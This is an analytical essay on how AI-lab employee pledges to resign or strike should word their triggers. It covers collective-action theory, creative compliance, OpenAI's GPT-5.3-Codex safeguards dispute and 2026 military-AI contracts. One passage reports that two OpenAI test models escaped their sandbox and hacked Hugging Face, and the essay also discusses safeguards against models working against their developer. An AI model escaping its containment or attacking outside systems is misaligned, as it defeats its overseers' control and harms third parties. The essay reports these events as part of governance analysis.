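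Nationality may also matter. In a study by the law professor Justin Levinson, students in Beijing attributed more culpable states of mind to the same defendants than students at Harvard and Berkeley did. Such a difference would complicate a pledge like the May proposal, whose provisional list of labs includes Alibaba and DeepSeek.

### How far the experiments apply to lab employees

The subjects were lay people judging stories of about 73 words, most of which concerned harm that one careless or malicious person can do. Employees of a lab know far more about its models than the subjects knew about John, and they can discuss a release for days. Ginther and colleagues warn that jurors who deliberate together may judge differently from people who answer alone online.

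In other respects the subjects had an easier task. The stories told them what John was thinking, whereas signatories would have to infer what managers knew from messages, meetings and test results. The researchers also made sure that John never had a good reason for taking the risk. A lab can nearly always offer one, such as the medical research a model might speed up or a rival about to release something similar. Signatories would probably argue most about whether that reason justified the risk.

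The subjects also knew how each story ended, which matters because of hindsight bias. People who know that something happened tend to overestimate how likely they would have thought it beforehand. In *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, a review of how psychology bears on rules and standards, Korobkin (2000) worries that this bias will lead courts to condemn conduct that was reasonable at the time. A pledge faces the opposite danger, because signatories have to judge a release before anyone has come to harm, when the risk will seem smaller than it would afterwards. They might all agree that a release was reckless once it had caused a disaster, but by then their resignations would achieve little.

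The accuracy figures therefore don't reliably predict how lab employees would vote. A better test would give employees realistic incidents at a lab, with conflicting evidence and plausible excuses. Outside the experiments, there is little evidence beyond a few real disputes, such as the one over a 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons. The experiments do show that readers can still apply a vague term differently after it has been defined, so borrowing a legal definition may help less than drafters hope.

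### Reading a vague word in one's own favour

The subjects had nothing to lose if John was guilty. A signatory who decides that the lab has been reckless has to give up a job, or at least some pay. Korobkin describes a self-serving bias, a tendency to interpret ambiguous information in whatever way benefits oneself. In one set of experiments, people playing the plaintiff or the defendant read the same account of a lawsuit, and each group thought the facts favoured its own side. The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein are well known for experiments of this kind.

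Korobkin expects the bias to do more damage under standards than under rules, because a rule leaves less to interpret. If the law forbids unreasonable noise, people holding a party will think their music is reasonable and their neighbours will disagree. In a custody case about "the best interests of the child", both parents will usually expect to win. A driver doing 80 in a 65 mph zone has much less room for self-deception.

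Something similar happens when people share a resource of unknown size. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) describes experiments in which people who were less certain how much there was tended to overestimate it and take too much. Self-interest could explain this, or people may simply confuse a wide range of possible amounts with a high average.

Unvested equity, which employees have been promised but will receive only if they stay for a certain time, gives lab employees an unusually strong reason to read an open trigger narrowly. Suppose one engineer would forfeit $2 million by resigning this month and another would forfeit $50,000. Both may be tempted to decide that a release was careless rather than reckless, but the first has forty times as much money at stake.

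Almost everyone with unvested shares has a reason to read "reckless" too narrowly. Ordinary confusion would do less harm, because some signatories would read the word too broadly and others too narrowly, and their mistakes would partly cancel out. The pressure from equity is often greatest on senior staff with large grants, whose opinions influence colleagues most. It also grows with the share price, so a word that seemed clear when people signed may seem less clear after the price rises.

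A few signatories will have the opposite motive. Someone with a generous offer from a rival lab may find it easy to see a release as reckless when others consider it harmless. It is hard to tell how strong either effect would be, because the people who played plaintiffs in experiments did not stand to lose $2 million.

### Why shared judgement restrains the powerful

These disagreements would matter less if a single resignation could change a lab's behaviour. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) studies a similar problem between citizens and rulers. In a simple version, a ruler can survive resistance from either of two groups of citizens but not from both. A group loses something by resisting, so neither wants to do it alone. If the ruler seizes one group's land and the other doesn't regard that as a transgression, the ruler gets away with it.

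Weingast treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem. A ruler respects limits only out of self-interest, when the ruler expects citizens to react together if a limit is crossed. Citizens can do that only if they agree on what counts as crossing it, and groups with different interests may struggle to agree without help. In a pledge, the lab corresponds to the ruler and the signatories to the citizens.

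Hadfield and Weingast, in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, ask what kind of help would be enough. Their model has two buyers and a seller who can cheat them. Each buyer has a private opinion about which acts count as cheating. Cheating is unprofitable for the seller only if both buyers respond by not trading for a period. The buyers see everything the seller does but can't discuss it, so each has to guess whether the other will also consider a given act cheating.

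The solution is a public scheme that classifies acts as breaches or not. Each buyer has to agree with it only often enough to prefer joint boycotts under the scheme to having no deterrent. Similarly, a signatory who fears biological weapons might accept a pledge trigger that fires in some cases they don't care about, because it also commits colleagues to act in the cases they do.

Hadfield and Weingast derive several conditions for such a scheme. It must be public, clear, free of contradictions and stable, so that people can rely on it later. It must be general enough to cover new cases, and the reasoning behind its verdicts must be impartial and open to everyone. Anyone affected must be able to present evidence when something unexpected happens. A recognised authority must resolve ambiguities, as the Law Speaker did in medieval Iceland.

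A pledge against "reckless deployment" is public and general, and its text may never change. But it is unclear, and nobody has the authority to settle doubts about it unless the signatories appoint someone to interpret it. The trigger about the evaluator's report is clearer but covers new cases less well. For clarity, Hadfield and Weingast want general principles and an open process for applying them, rather than a list of everything in advance, since no list could be complete. Their proposal is closer to a court than to either trigger.

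They also explain why groups can tolerate less vagueness than individuals. A buyer who is 80% sure that an act was a breach might risk acting alone. But before joining a boycott, the buyer has to predict what the other buyer will conclude, what that buyer expects the first to conclude, and so on. A little doubt at each step can be enough to stop both from joining.

The theory fits a pledge to stop work for K months better than a pledge to resign. Hadfield and Weingast's buyers give up one period of trade and then return, accepting the loss because it deters future cheating. Someone who joins a temporary stoppage can make a similar calculation. Someone who resigns won't be there to benefit from the lab's better behaviour, so keeping the pledge has to depend more on conscience or on concern for how the lab affects everyone else. Signatories do have one advantage over the buyers, because they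 can talk to one another.

### One hundred signatories

A small calculation shows how much a group's action can depend on agreement. Suppose 100 people sign a pledge that takes effect only if at least 60 of them conclude that the trigger has fired. Each studies the release alone and has the same probability, p, of saying yes. The chance of at least 60 yeses is the sum of

C(100, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(100 − k)

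for every k from 60 to 100, where C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 100.

If p, each signatory's chance of saying yes, is 0.5, the pledge takes effect about 3% of the time. At 0.6 the chance is 54%, and at 0.7 it is 99%. A modest change in how people read a word can therefore decide whether a pledge works. For example, if unvested equity lowers p from 0.7 to 0.6, the pledge's chance of taking effect falls from 99% to 54%.

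Recruiting more people doesn't solve this. If p is 0.58, 100 signatories have a 38% chance of reaching 60 yeses, but 1,000 signatories have only an 11% chance of reaching 600, because a larger group's share of yeses tends to be closer to its average, which here is below the threshold. Lowering the threshold works better. If 100 signatories need only 50 yeses instead of 60, the chance of success rises from 3% to 54% when p is 0.5, and from 54% to 98% when p is 0.6.

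The threshold can also protect signatories from a mistaken walkout, even when the wording is loose, provided their mistakes are independent. If the lab has done nothing seriously wrong and each signatory has a 40% chance of mistakenly thinking otherwise, the chance of 60 yeses is less than one in ten thousand. The difficult cases are those in which a narrow majority thinks the trigger has fired.

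The calculation so far assumes that nobody has to resign before learning the result. Suppose instead that each person must decide whether to resign without knowing what the others will do, and that everyone knows p is 0.6. A signatory who thinks the trigger has fired needs at least 59 of the other 99 to agree, and the chance of that is about 58%. Anyone who wants to be 80% sure that enough others agree will stay. If everyone is that cautious, nobody resigns, even though there was a 54% chance that at least 60 of the 100 privately agreed the trigger had fired. If p were 0.7, the same signatory would be about 99% sure that enough others agreed and would resign.

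A confidential count avoids this trap. A third party could collect the verdicts and announce the result only if there were 60 yeses, so nobody would have to go first. That would remove the fear of acting alone, but it would not make people agree about what "reckless" means.

### When signatories influence one another

It is unrealistic to assume that signatories judge independently, because colleagues read the same internal messages and listen to the same few respected people. Suppose everyone reads a senior safety researcher's memo about the release. The memo is equally likely to be alarming, which raises each person's chance of saying yes by 0.2, or reassuring, which lowers it by 0.2. The average chance stays the same, but the results are very different.

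| Average chance that a signatory says yes | Chance of 60 yeses if people judge independently | Chance of 60 yeses if everyone reads the memo |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 49% |
| 0.6 | 54% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 99% | 51% |

With the memo, a group that would almost certainly have failed to act becomes much more likely to act, and a group that was almost certain to act becomes less reliable. In every row, the outcome depends mostly on which memo the researcher writes. An accurate memo can help signatories reach the right answer, but one persuasive mistake can mislead all of them, whereas a hundred people judging independently would have to make the mistake separately.

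People also watch what their colleagues do. Suppose 40 of the 100 will publicly declare that the trigger has fired no matter what anyone else does. Ten more will join once they see 40 declarations, and another ten once they see 50. The count reaches 60, the pledge takes effect, and the group walks out. If one of the original 40 is on holiday, the count stops at 39 and nobody walks out, even though opinions in the group are almost identical.

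Employees may also misread their colleagues' silence. On the first morning after a release, when nobody has declared anything, a worried employee may assume that colleagues have looked into it and found nothing wrong. If they are all waiting for one another, widespread alarm may go unnoticed. This is less likely with a trigger based on a missing report, because once it is common knowledge that the report is missing, everyone knows what colleagues will conclude.

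### Experiments with uncertain thresholds

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment on how uncertainty affects joint action when money is at stake. 400 German students played a game in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

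When players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. When they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups reached it. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, groups bought about 77 chips on average, and only one group reduced its risk of loss at all, to 93%. The share of players who bought fewer chips than they had pledged was 2% with the known threshold and 82% with the uncertain one.

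In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) compared several ranges to find out how much uncertainty a group could tolerate.

| Where the threshold could be | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
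| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 game still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. When the range was only ten chips wider, every group was certain to suffer the loss.

Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted a sharp break of this kind. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 to its buyer, so its net cost is €0.95. Once a group's total is within a range ten chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. In a range 20 chips wide, it lowers the chance by only 5 points, worth €0.75, so a selfish player keeps the money. The break-even width is 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

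This is only a loose analogy for a vague trigger. The players knew exactly what a contribution was and when they would lose money. They were unsure only how many chips would be enough, which is more like not knowing how many resignations would change a lab's decision. But a vague trigger creates a related doubt, because signatories can't tell whether enough colleagues will interpret it as they do for their own sacrifice to make a difference. The players also knew the odds, whereas nobody can say how likely colleagues are to agree that a release was reckless.

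In these results, uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, so signatories may be able to act together while disagreeing about how bad an AI catastrophe would be. They have more reason to agree on the point at which they must act. A vague line may still be better than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) cites research in which groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperated more than groups with no threshold.

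Hurlstone and colleagues also tested whether a group can recover if the uncertainty shrinks later. In their experiment, 240 people played ten rounds in groups of six. Ten of the 40 groups knew from the start that the threshold was $120, while the other 30 knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, ten of those 30 groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and another ten that it was between $108 and $132. Only the narrower range encouraged cooperation, and even that did not reliably prevent the loss. The researchers had suspected that groups might cooperate too little at first to catch up in time. Signatories who leave "reckless" undefined until a disputed release would face a similar problem.

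## How would a lab behave near a precise line and near a vague one?

A lab that knows about a pledge will plan its releases around it. Its managers have to guess whether enough signatories would call a release reckless, rather than decide for themselves whether it is. They also have to guess how much a walkout would hurt the lab and whether they could get the same result without one. Precise wording makes the guessing easier, but it also shows managers what they would have to change to stay within the text.

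### Keeping to the letter

Companies often obey a rule in a way that defeats its purpose, which McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, calls "creative compliance". In one of McBarnet's British examples, financial firms avoided national insurance contributions, a charge on wages, by paying bonuses in shares. When the government extended the charge to anything traded on a recognised exchange, the firms switched to fine wine, which employees could also sell immediately.

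A more elaborate device, the "orphan subsidiary", helped companies hide debts in the 1980s. The law required a company to include its subsidiaries in its accounts, and defined a subsidiary as a firm in which the parent owned more than half the equity or controlled who sat on the board. A parent could set up a firm, take half the shares, give the other half to its bank, and let each side appoint half the directors. The parent's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one, so the parent could win every vote even though the firm met neither part of the definition.

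Companies also avoid triggers in private contracts. A bank may reserve the right to call in a loan if the borrower's debts grow too large relative to its equity. McBarnet (2010), in *Financial Engineering or Legal Engineering?*, describes how borrowers moved debts off their books to stay within the limit. Banks sold them these schemes, and one department of a bank could be undermining the terms of loans made by another.

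A lab could get around the trigger about the evaluator's report in the same way. It could call a new model an update to an old one, offer it as a "research preview" to a hundred thousand people who are not technically customers, or license it to a partner and let the partner release it. If the drafters had exempted security repairs, the lab could ship a new capability along with a repair. It could also give the evaluator one afternoon with the model and release it as soon as a two-page report arrived. Managers could do all of this without lying. McBarnet thinks creative compliance works especially well against rigid definitions and thresholds, because a lawyer can read them as recipes for avoidance.

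Even a lab that doesn't want to cheat has little reason to do more than a precise trigger requires. Johnston (1991), in *Uncertainty, Chaos, and the Torts Process*, points out that a driver who barely complies with a clear rule is as safe from liability as one who takes far more care. Johnston expects drivers to take more care than the rule requires only when an accident would hurt them even if they weren't liable, such as through legal costs or their own injuries.

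Labs have reasons of that kind too. In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the incident fell outside that law's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI revealed the incident anyway and says it paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its security.

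Johnston also expects people to break a clear rule when the consequences of obeying it would be far too severe, as in an emergency. A lab with a dangerous flaw to fix might ship the repair without waiting for the report and hope that signatories would excuse the breach.

### When the lab has to guess

*Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) analyses a company that profits from harming others and doesn't know how much harm a court will tolerate, such as a railway whose sparks may set fire to nearby fields. Doubt about the standard weakens deterrence, because the company may escape punishment. But it also gives the company a reason to be careful, because each extra precaution lowers its chance of having to pay at all. Either effect can be larger, so a vague standard may produce too little care or too much.

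A company facing a fixed penalty takes a little more risk whenever the gain exceeds the penalty times the added chance of incurring it. A mass resignation is roughly a fixed penalty, since the lab loses the same people whether it crosses the line by a little or a lot.

Suppose a lab gains 1 for each unit of risk it takes, up to 15 units, and nothing for risk beyond that. If employees walk out under the pledge, the lab loses L. With a precise line that triggers the walkout at any risk above 10 units, the lab can stop at 10 and gain 10, or go to 15 and gain 15 − L. Going to 15 leaves it with 7 if L is 8 and 3 if L is 12, so it stops at 10 in both cases.

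Now suppose that the trigger is "reckless deployment", and that the chance of its firing rises evenly from 0 at 5 units to 1 at 15. At x units of risk, for x between 5 and 15, the lab can expect to gain

x − L × (x − 5) / 10.

Each unit past 5 gains the lab 1 and raises the chance of a walkout by 10 percentage points. If a walkout would lose the lab L, each of these units adds an expected loss of L/10. When L is 8, that loss is 0.8 per unit, so the lab goes to 15, where a walkout is certain, and ends up with 7. When L is 12, the loss is 1.2 per unit, so the lab stops at 5 and keeps its gain of 5. When L is 10, the gain and expected loss from each unit are equal.

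The same vague word can therefore lead a lab to ignore a pledge or to stay well away from the line, depending on how much a walkout would hurt the lab. If a hundred people have signed and the lab could replace them within a month, they need a precise trigger, because a vague one may not restrain the lab at all. If most of the senior researchers have signed, vague wording is less dangerous and may even make the lab more careful than a precise line at 10 would.

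The amount of vagueness matters as well. Suppose the drafters add examples that narrow the doubtful range to between 8 and 12 units.

| Where the pledge might fire | Risk the lab takes if L is 8 | Risk the lab takes if L is 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10 exactly | 10 | 10 |
| Somewhere from 8 to 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Somewhere from 5 to 15 | 15 | 5 |

When L is 8, the lab stops at the bottom of any range centred on 10 that is less than 6 units wide, and goes to 15 if the range is wider. More doubt therefore makes this lab more cautious until the range reaches 6 units, beyond which the lab no longer tries to avoid a walkout.

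Johnston similarly concludes that people tend to be slightly too careful when courts judge fairly accurately. He adds that judges and juries agree most easily about extreme cases, so the excess care should appear mainly in ordinary ones. A lab can be fairly sure that signatories would condemn a release against the evaluator's advice, but much less sure how they would react to three weeks of testing instead of four. Many signatories would welcome extra caution, but not if the lab delayed an urgent repair for fear of their reaction.

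Calfee and Craswell show that a vague standard can cause overcompliance even when a court is equally likely to be too strict or too lenient. They suggest a smaller penalty for slight violations and a more lenient standard. In a pledge, the drafters could limit the response to a minor breach to a short stoppage, or replace "reckless" with "grossly reckless".

### What the example leaves out

Drafters who want a very cautious lab can draw a precise line lower, without resorting to vague wording. The lab will respect a line as long as stopping there earns more than 15 − L. If L is 12, the lab would stop at a line drawn at 4 units, taking less risk than it does under the vague trigger.

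The lab may even prefer a strict line to a vague one. Its gain under the vague trigger is 7 or 5, depending on L, but under a precise line at 8 it would be 8 in both cases. Baker and Raskolnikov observe in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that large, well-advised corporations will accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear. Signatories could use this in bargaining by offering to make the trigger precise if management accepts a stricter one.

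All of this assumes that the drafters can draw a line on risk itself, but nobody knows how to measure risk in units. They have to use a substitute, such as the date of a report, and a lab can exploit the difference between the two through creative compliance. Suppose the lab could relabel a release and take all 15 units of risk without crossing the line, with legal work and embarrassment reducing its gain by 2. It would gain 13, compared with 10 if it stopped at the line, and L would be irrelevant because the pledge would never be triggered. In this example, a precise line at 10 restrains the lab only if getting around it would reduce the gain by more than 5.

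How vague a trigger is for the lab also depends on how signatories decide whether it has fired. In the earlier group of 100 signatories, 60 must agree that it has. If each person's chance of saying yes rises evenly from 0 at 5 units of risk to 1 at 15, and they judge independently, the pledge has a 3% chance of firing at 10 units, 54% at 11 and 99% at 12. The vote therefore turns a vague word into a fairly sharp line, and a lab that knew its staff this well would stop at about 10 units whether L was 8 or 12. But if everyone reads the senior researcher's memo, the chance at 10 units is 49%, and the lab mostly has to guess what the senior researcher will write.

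### Whether GPT-4.1 was a "frontier" model

Labs have argued about whether their own published commitments applied to particular models. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies a major model. The company told TechCrunch that the model would not get a separate one because it was not a frontier model. Critics replied that GPT-4.1 outperformed some of OpenAI's existing models, particularly at programming, and that greater ability made a safety report more important.

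OpenAI had a reasonable case that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, since it was not the company's most capable model overall. But a pledge triggered by the release of "a frontier model without a system card" would have left signatories arguing about the word "frontier", even though the system card was clearly missing. The wording "any new model offered to customers" would have covered GPT-4.1, but it would also have covered many small models that worried nobody.

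### Which safeguards GPT-5.3-Codex needed

A more serious dispute began in February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), includes a table of what the company must do when a model reaches "High" capability in cybersecurity, meaning that it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. The column on safeguards requires protection against misalignment, meaning the model itself working against the company, before large-scale internal use, and it attaches no further condition. The column on dangers, however, describes the risk that such a model could escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

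GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released it without the required misalignment safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). If so, OpenAI broke both its own framework and SB 53.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were not required. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said OpenAI had meant to require the safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex did. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it had complied with the law, and that indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts supported its conclusion about autonomy.

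Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI's reading is possible, because a safeguard might apply only to the danger described beside it. The critics' reading is more natural, because the framework doesn't state that limit. Another table in the framework requires a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any tracked category. This seems to support the critics, but the requirement is in the row for long-range autonomy, so OpenAI could argue that it too applies only to autonomous models.

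The choice of reading mattered because OpenAI admitted in the system card that its internal monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal use, and that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy. It also wrote there that the model's results in simulated cyberattacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". This makes the missing tests harder to overlook, though it doesn't prove that the model met the framework's definition. When OpenAI published the framework, the blogger thezvi had objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that it moved long-range autonomy from the dangers OpenAI tracked most closely to a list for further research.

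Signatories whose trigger was "the lab breaks its own safety framework" would have faced the same dispute, even though that trigger looks factual. The High rating was also ambiguous. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the model "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", while the system card described the rating as a precaution taken without definitive evidence. A trigger about models that the lab *treats* as High would avoid this difficulty, because signatories could look up the lab's decision.

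### Evasion by argument

Companies that can argue their way out of a table can also argue about "reckless". In 1989, British lawmakers tried to stop orphan subsidiaries by adopting a broad definition based on whether a parent actually exercised control, and deliberately chose not to define it further. Companies responded with what McBarnet calls the "deadlocked joint venture". Two companies each took half of a firm and claimed that neither controlled it, so it appeared in neither company's accounts.

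Tax advisers adapted to broad principles too. In the *Ramsay* case, British judges looked past the legal form of a series of circular transactions that created an artificial loss. They remarked that the transactions had no business purpose and were "all over by lunch". In later schemes, advisers spread the transactions over a longer time and gave them a business purpose, which they carefully recorded in the minutes.

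A lab worried about the word "reckless" could build a similar file. Before each release it could commission a risk assessment, list the benefits to medicine, and record a discussion of what rivals were about to launch. Some of this work might make the release safer, since people who have to write down a danger may act on it. But signatories could not easily tell from the file whether managers had weighed the risk or had chosen a release date and written up their reasons afterwards.

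Open wording also requires someone willing to use it. The British panel that policed company accounts from 1991 could reject accounts that obeyed every detailed rule but failed to give a "true and fair view". When McBarnet wrote ten years later, the panel had never used that power against creative compliance. Using it risked a defeat in court, which would encourage avoidance. Signatories risk their own jobs, so they may be even more hesitant. McBarnet warns that companies can treat a failure to object as approval. If a lab makes a doubtful release and nobody walks out, it may take that as a sign of where the line is and go a little further next time.

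Managers may also ask signatories to explain what they mean by "reckless". Signatories would find it hard to refuse, but McBarnet found that guidance on a broad principle can become a new set of rules for companies to work around. If signatories published how they would respond to hypothetical incidents, the lab would learn which releases nearly all of them had agreed to tolerate.

Signatories can usually see evasion by redesign more easily than evasion by interpretation. To avoid the trigger about the evaluator's report, the lab has to change something, such as a product's name, its list of customers or the company that releases it, and some signatories will probably have helped make the change. Colleagues can compare a "research preview" used by a hundred thousand people with the model it replaced. To evade an open trigger, the lab may only have to give reasons why it doesn't apply, and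 those reasons look the same whether or not managers believe them. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was unusually visible for an argument about interpretation because OpenAI had published both the framework and its reading of it. Critics could therefore point to the disputed entry in a table, which is more definite than a word like "reckless".

Even if signatories recognize that a release has been relabelled to evade the trigger, the pledge still doesn't cover it unless the drafters added a clause against avoidance. Signatories can also draw the wrong lesson from the evasion. Johnston argues that courts applying a clear rule mostly hear the cases it fits badly, so they turn to a flexible standard, and then a stream of borderline cases drives them back to rules. Similarly, drafters who want to abandon a precise trigger after one embarrassing evasion will hardly ever hear about the releases it prevented.

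## What happened when red lines on military AI were put into words in 2026?

Between February and April 2026, three AI companies and hundreds of their employees tried to put the same two worries about military AI into words. They feared that the US government would use AI models to watch Americans on a huge scale, and that it would let models choose whom to kill. They wrote contract terms, public promises and open letters rather than pledges to resign. But they had to choose their words much as the drafters of a pledge would, and lawyers soon looked for loopholes in the wording.

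The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes how the four companies involved at the start, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each signed a contract in July 2025, worth up to $200 million, to build AI prototypes for the military. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of its models. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. The phrase adds no limit beyond existing law, and the Pentagon's own lawyers are the first to decide what the law forbids.

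### Anthropic's two lines

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept two. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) states that Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained both lines in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), the day before a Pentagon deadline.

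The line on weapons is the more precise of the two. Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans "out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. The word "entirely" leaves few borderline cases, but it also makes the line narrow, since an officer who approves a hundred targets with one click is still in the loop. Amodei objected that today's models are too unreliable for such weapons, though he said the weapons may one day prove critical to national defence. The line could therefore lapse as models improve, and he didn't explain in the statement who would decide that they had improved enough.

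"Mass" surveillance is much more open. Nobody specified how many people it takes, or whether one search through everybody's records counts. thezvi noted in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that domestic mass surveillance is not a standard term in American law. Amodei's example was that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that a model could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Anthropic wanted to forbid this use, which "all lawful uses" would allow.

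The Pentagon's main complaint was about suppliers having a veto, not about these lines being vague, so better drafting could not have resolved it. In the court's account, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department.

Single words still mattered in the talks. The Pentagon offered to ensure "appropriate human oversight" and to keep the ability to override or disable the AI system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers considered "as appropriate" a loophole. thezvi agreed, because the department could decide that an override was inappropriate, perhaps because an enemy might exploit it, and the promise would then require nothing. By this account, the Pentagon eventually agreed to drop most uses of the phrase, and the talks broke down because it insisted on analysing bulk data about Americans. Both sides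 therefore knew which practice they were arguing about, even though "mass surveillance" was a vague term.

Anthropic refused the terms. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. A California court ruled in August that the government had acted illegally. But in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the risk label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

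The California ruling also contains a warning for anyone who drafts a pledge. Anthropic's restrictions on the Pentagon were purely contractual, and the company could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used its models. The Intercept reported that when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. If a pledge's trigger is "the military uses our model in an autonomous weapon", signatories would have to find out something that even the chief executive may be unable to learn. If the trigger is instead "our company signs a contract that permits it", they could check by reading the contract or a reliable report of it.

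### Letters asking for the same lines

In the open letter "We Will Not Be Divided", employees at Google and OpenAI asked their companies' leaders to keep refusing what they called the Pentagon's "current demands for permission to use our models" for domestic mass surveillance and for "autonomously killing people without human oversight". Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted just over 200 signatures on 27 February, and the total later approached a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

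The organisers kept the letter narrow to hold a broad coalition together. They objected to the companies giving *permission*, an act that employees have some hope of observing. But "human oversight" is looser than Amodei's definition, since it could mean approving each shot or reading a report the next morning. The words "current demands" also tied the letter to one negotiation, so a company could accept slightly different terms and maintain that it had never agreed to those demands.

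Alexander Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, organised a separate letter to Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. The Decoder reported that the signatories wanted Google to rule out surveillance of American citizens and autonomous weapons without human oversight. In a footnote, they acknowledged that many of them opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone in the world, but had left this out to improve their chances. Turner says about 250 people signed. He now regrets the omission because, he says, they gave away part of what they wanted before bargaining began. It is unclear whether a broader letter would have lost signatures, but the signatories of the narrower one didn't get the contract terms they asked for.

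### OpenAI's contract and its amendment

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, while the joint letter was still gathering signatures. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines in absolute terms. They rule out using OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as those made by a "social credit" system. Altman later called the deal "definitely rushed".

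The contract language that OpenAI published with these red lines is far more conditional. It allows the Pentagon to use the model for "all lawful purposes". The model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the ban covers fewer uses if the Pentagon relaxes its policy. The contract also forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, a phrase that seems to permit monitoring under almost any constraint.

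Much of the contract's text only refers to other rules, though naming them makes it look precise. It cites the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons, dated 25 January 2023. Readers reassured by the red lines would have had to study several statutes to learn what the contract added to them, and most of the lawyers who commented thought it added little.

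OpenAI replied that the contract locked in these laws and policies as they stood, so later changes would not weaken it. According to thezvi, almost all the legal opinions were against this reading. OpenAI's argument is most plausible for the directive, which has a date attached. The surveillance laws are identified only by the years in which Congress first passed them, and Congress has amended them since. Drafters who rely on another document can avoid this dispute by specifying the version.

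OpenAI also relied on protections outside the contract's wording. It would run the model only on cloud servers, and it argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself. It would also keep its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearances. These measures may protect more than the text does. The contract allows all lawful purposes, but OpenAI says it controls the filters, so Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts at George Washington University, asked which term would prevail if a filter blocked something lawful.

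After three days of criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added two sentences to their contract. Under the first, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, consistent with the laws listed in that sentence. In the second, the Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", even when it buys personal information commercially. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Altman also said that the National Security Agency (NSA) and similar agencies could not use OpenAI's services without a further change to the contract.

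The amendment is stricter in some ways. It names commercially acquired data, the use of which Amodei had objected to, and it covers "surveillance" rather than only "mass" surveillance, so watching a single person could count. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, thought the new wording would restrict the Pentagon more than current law does, provided the Pentagon acted in good faith.

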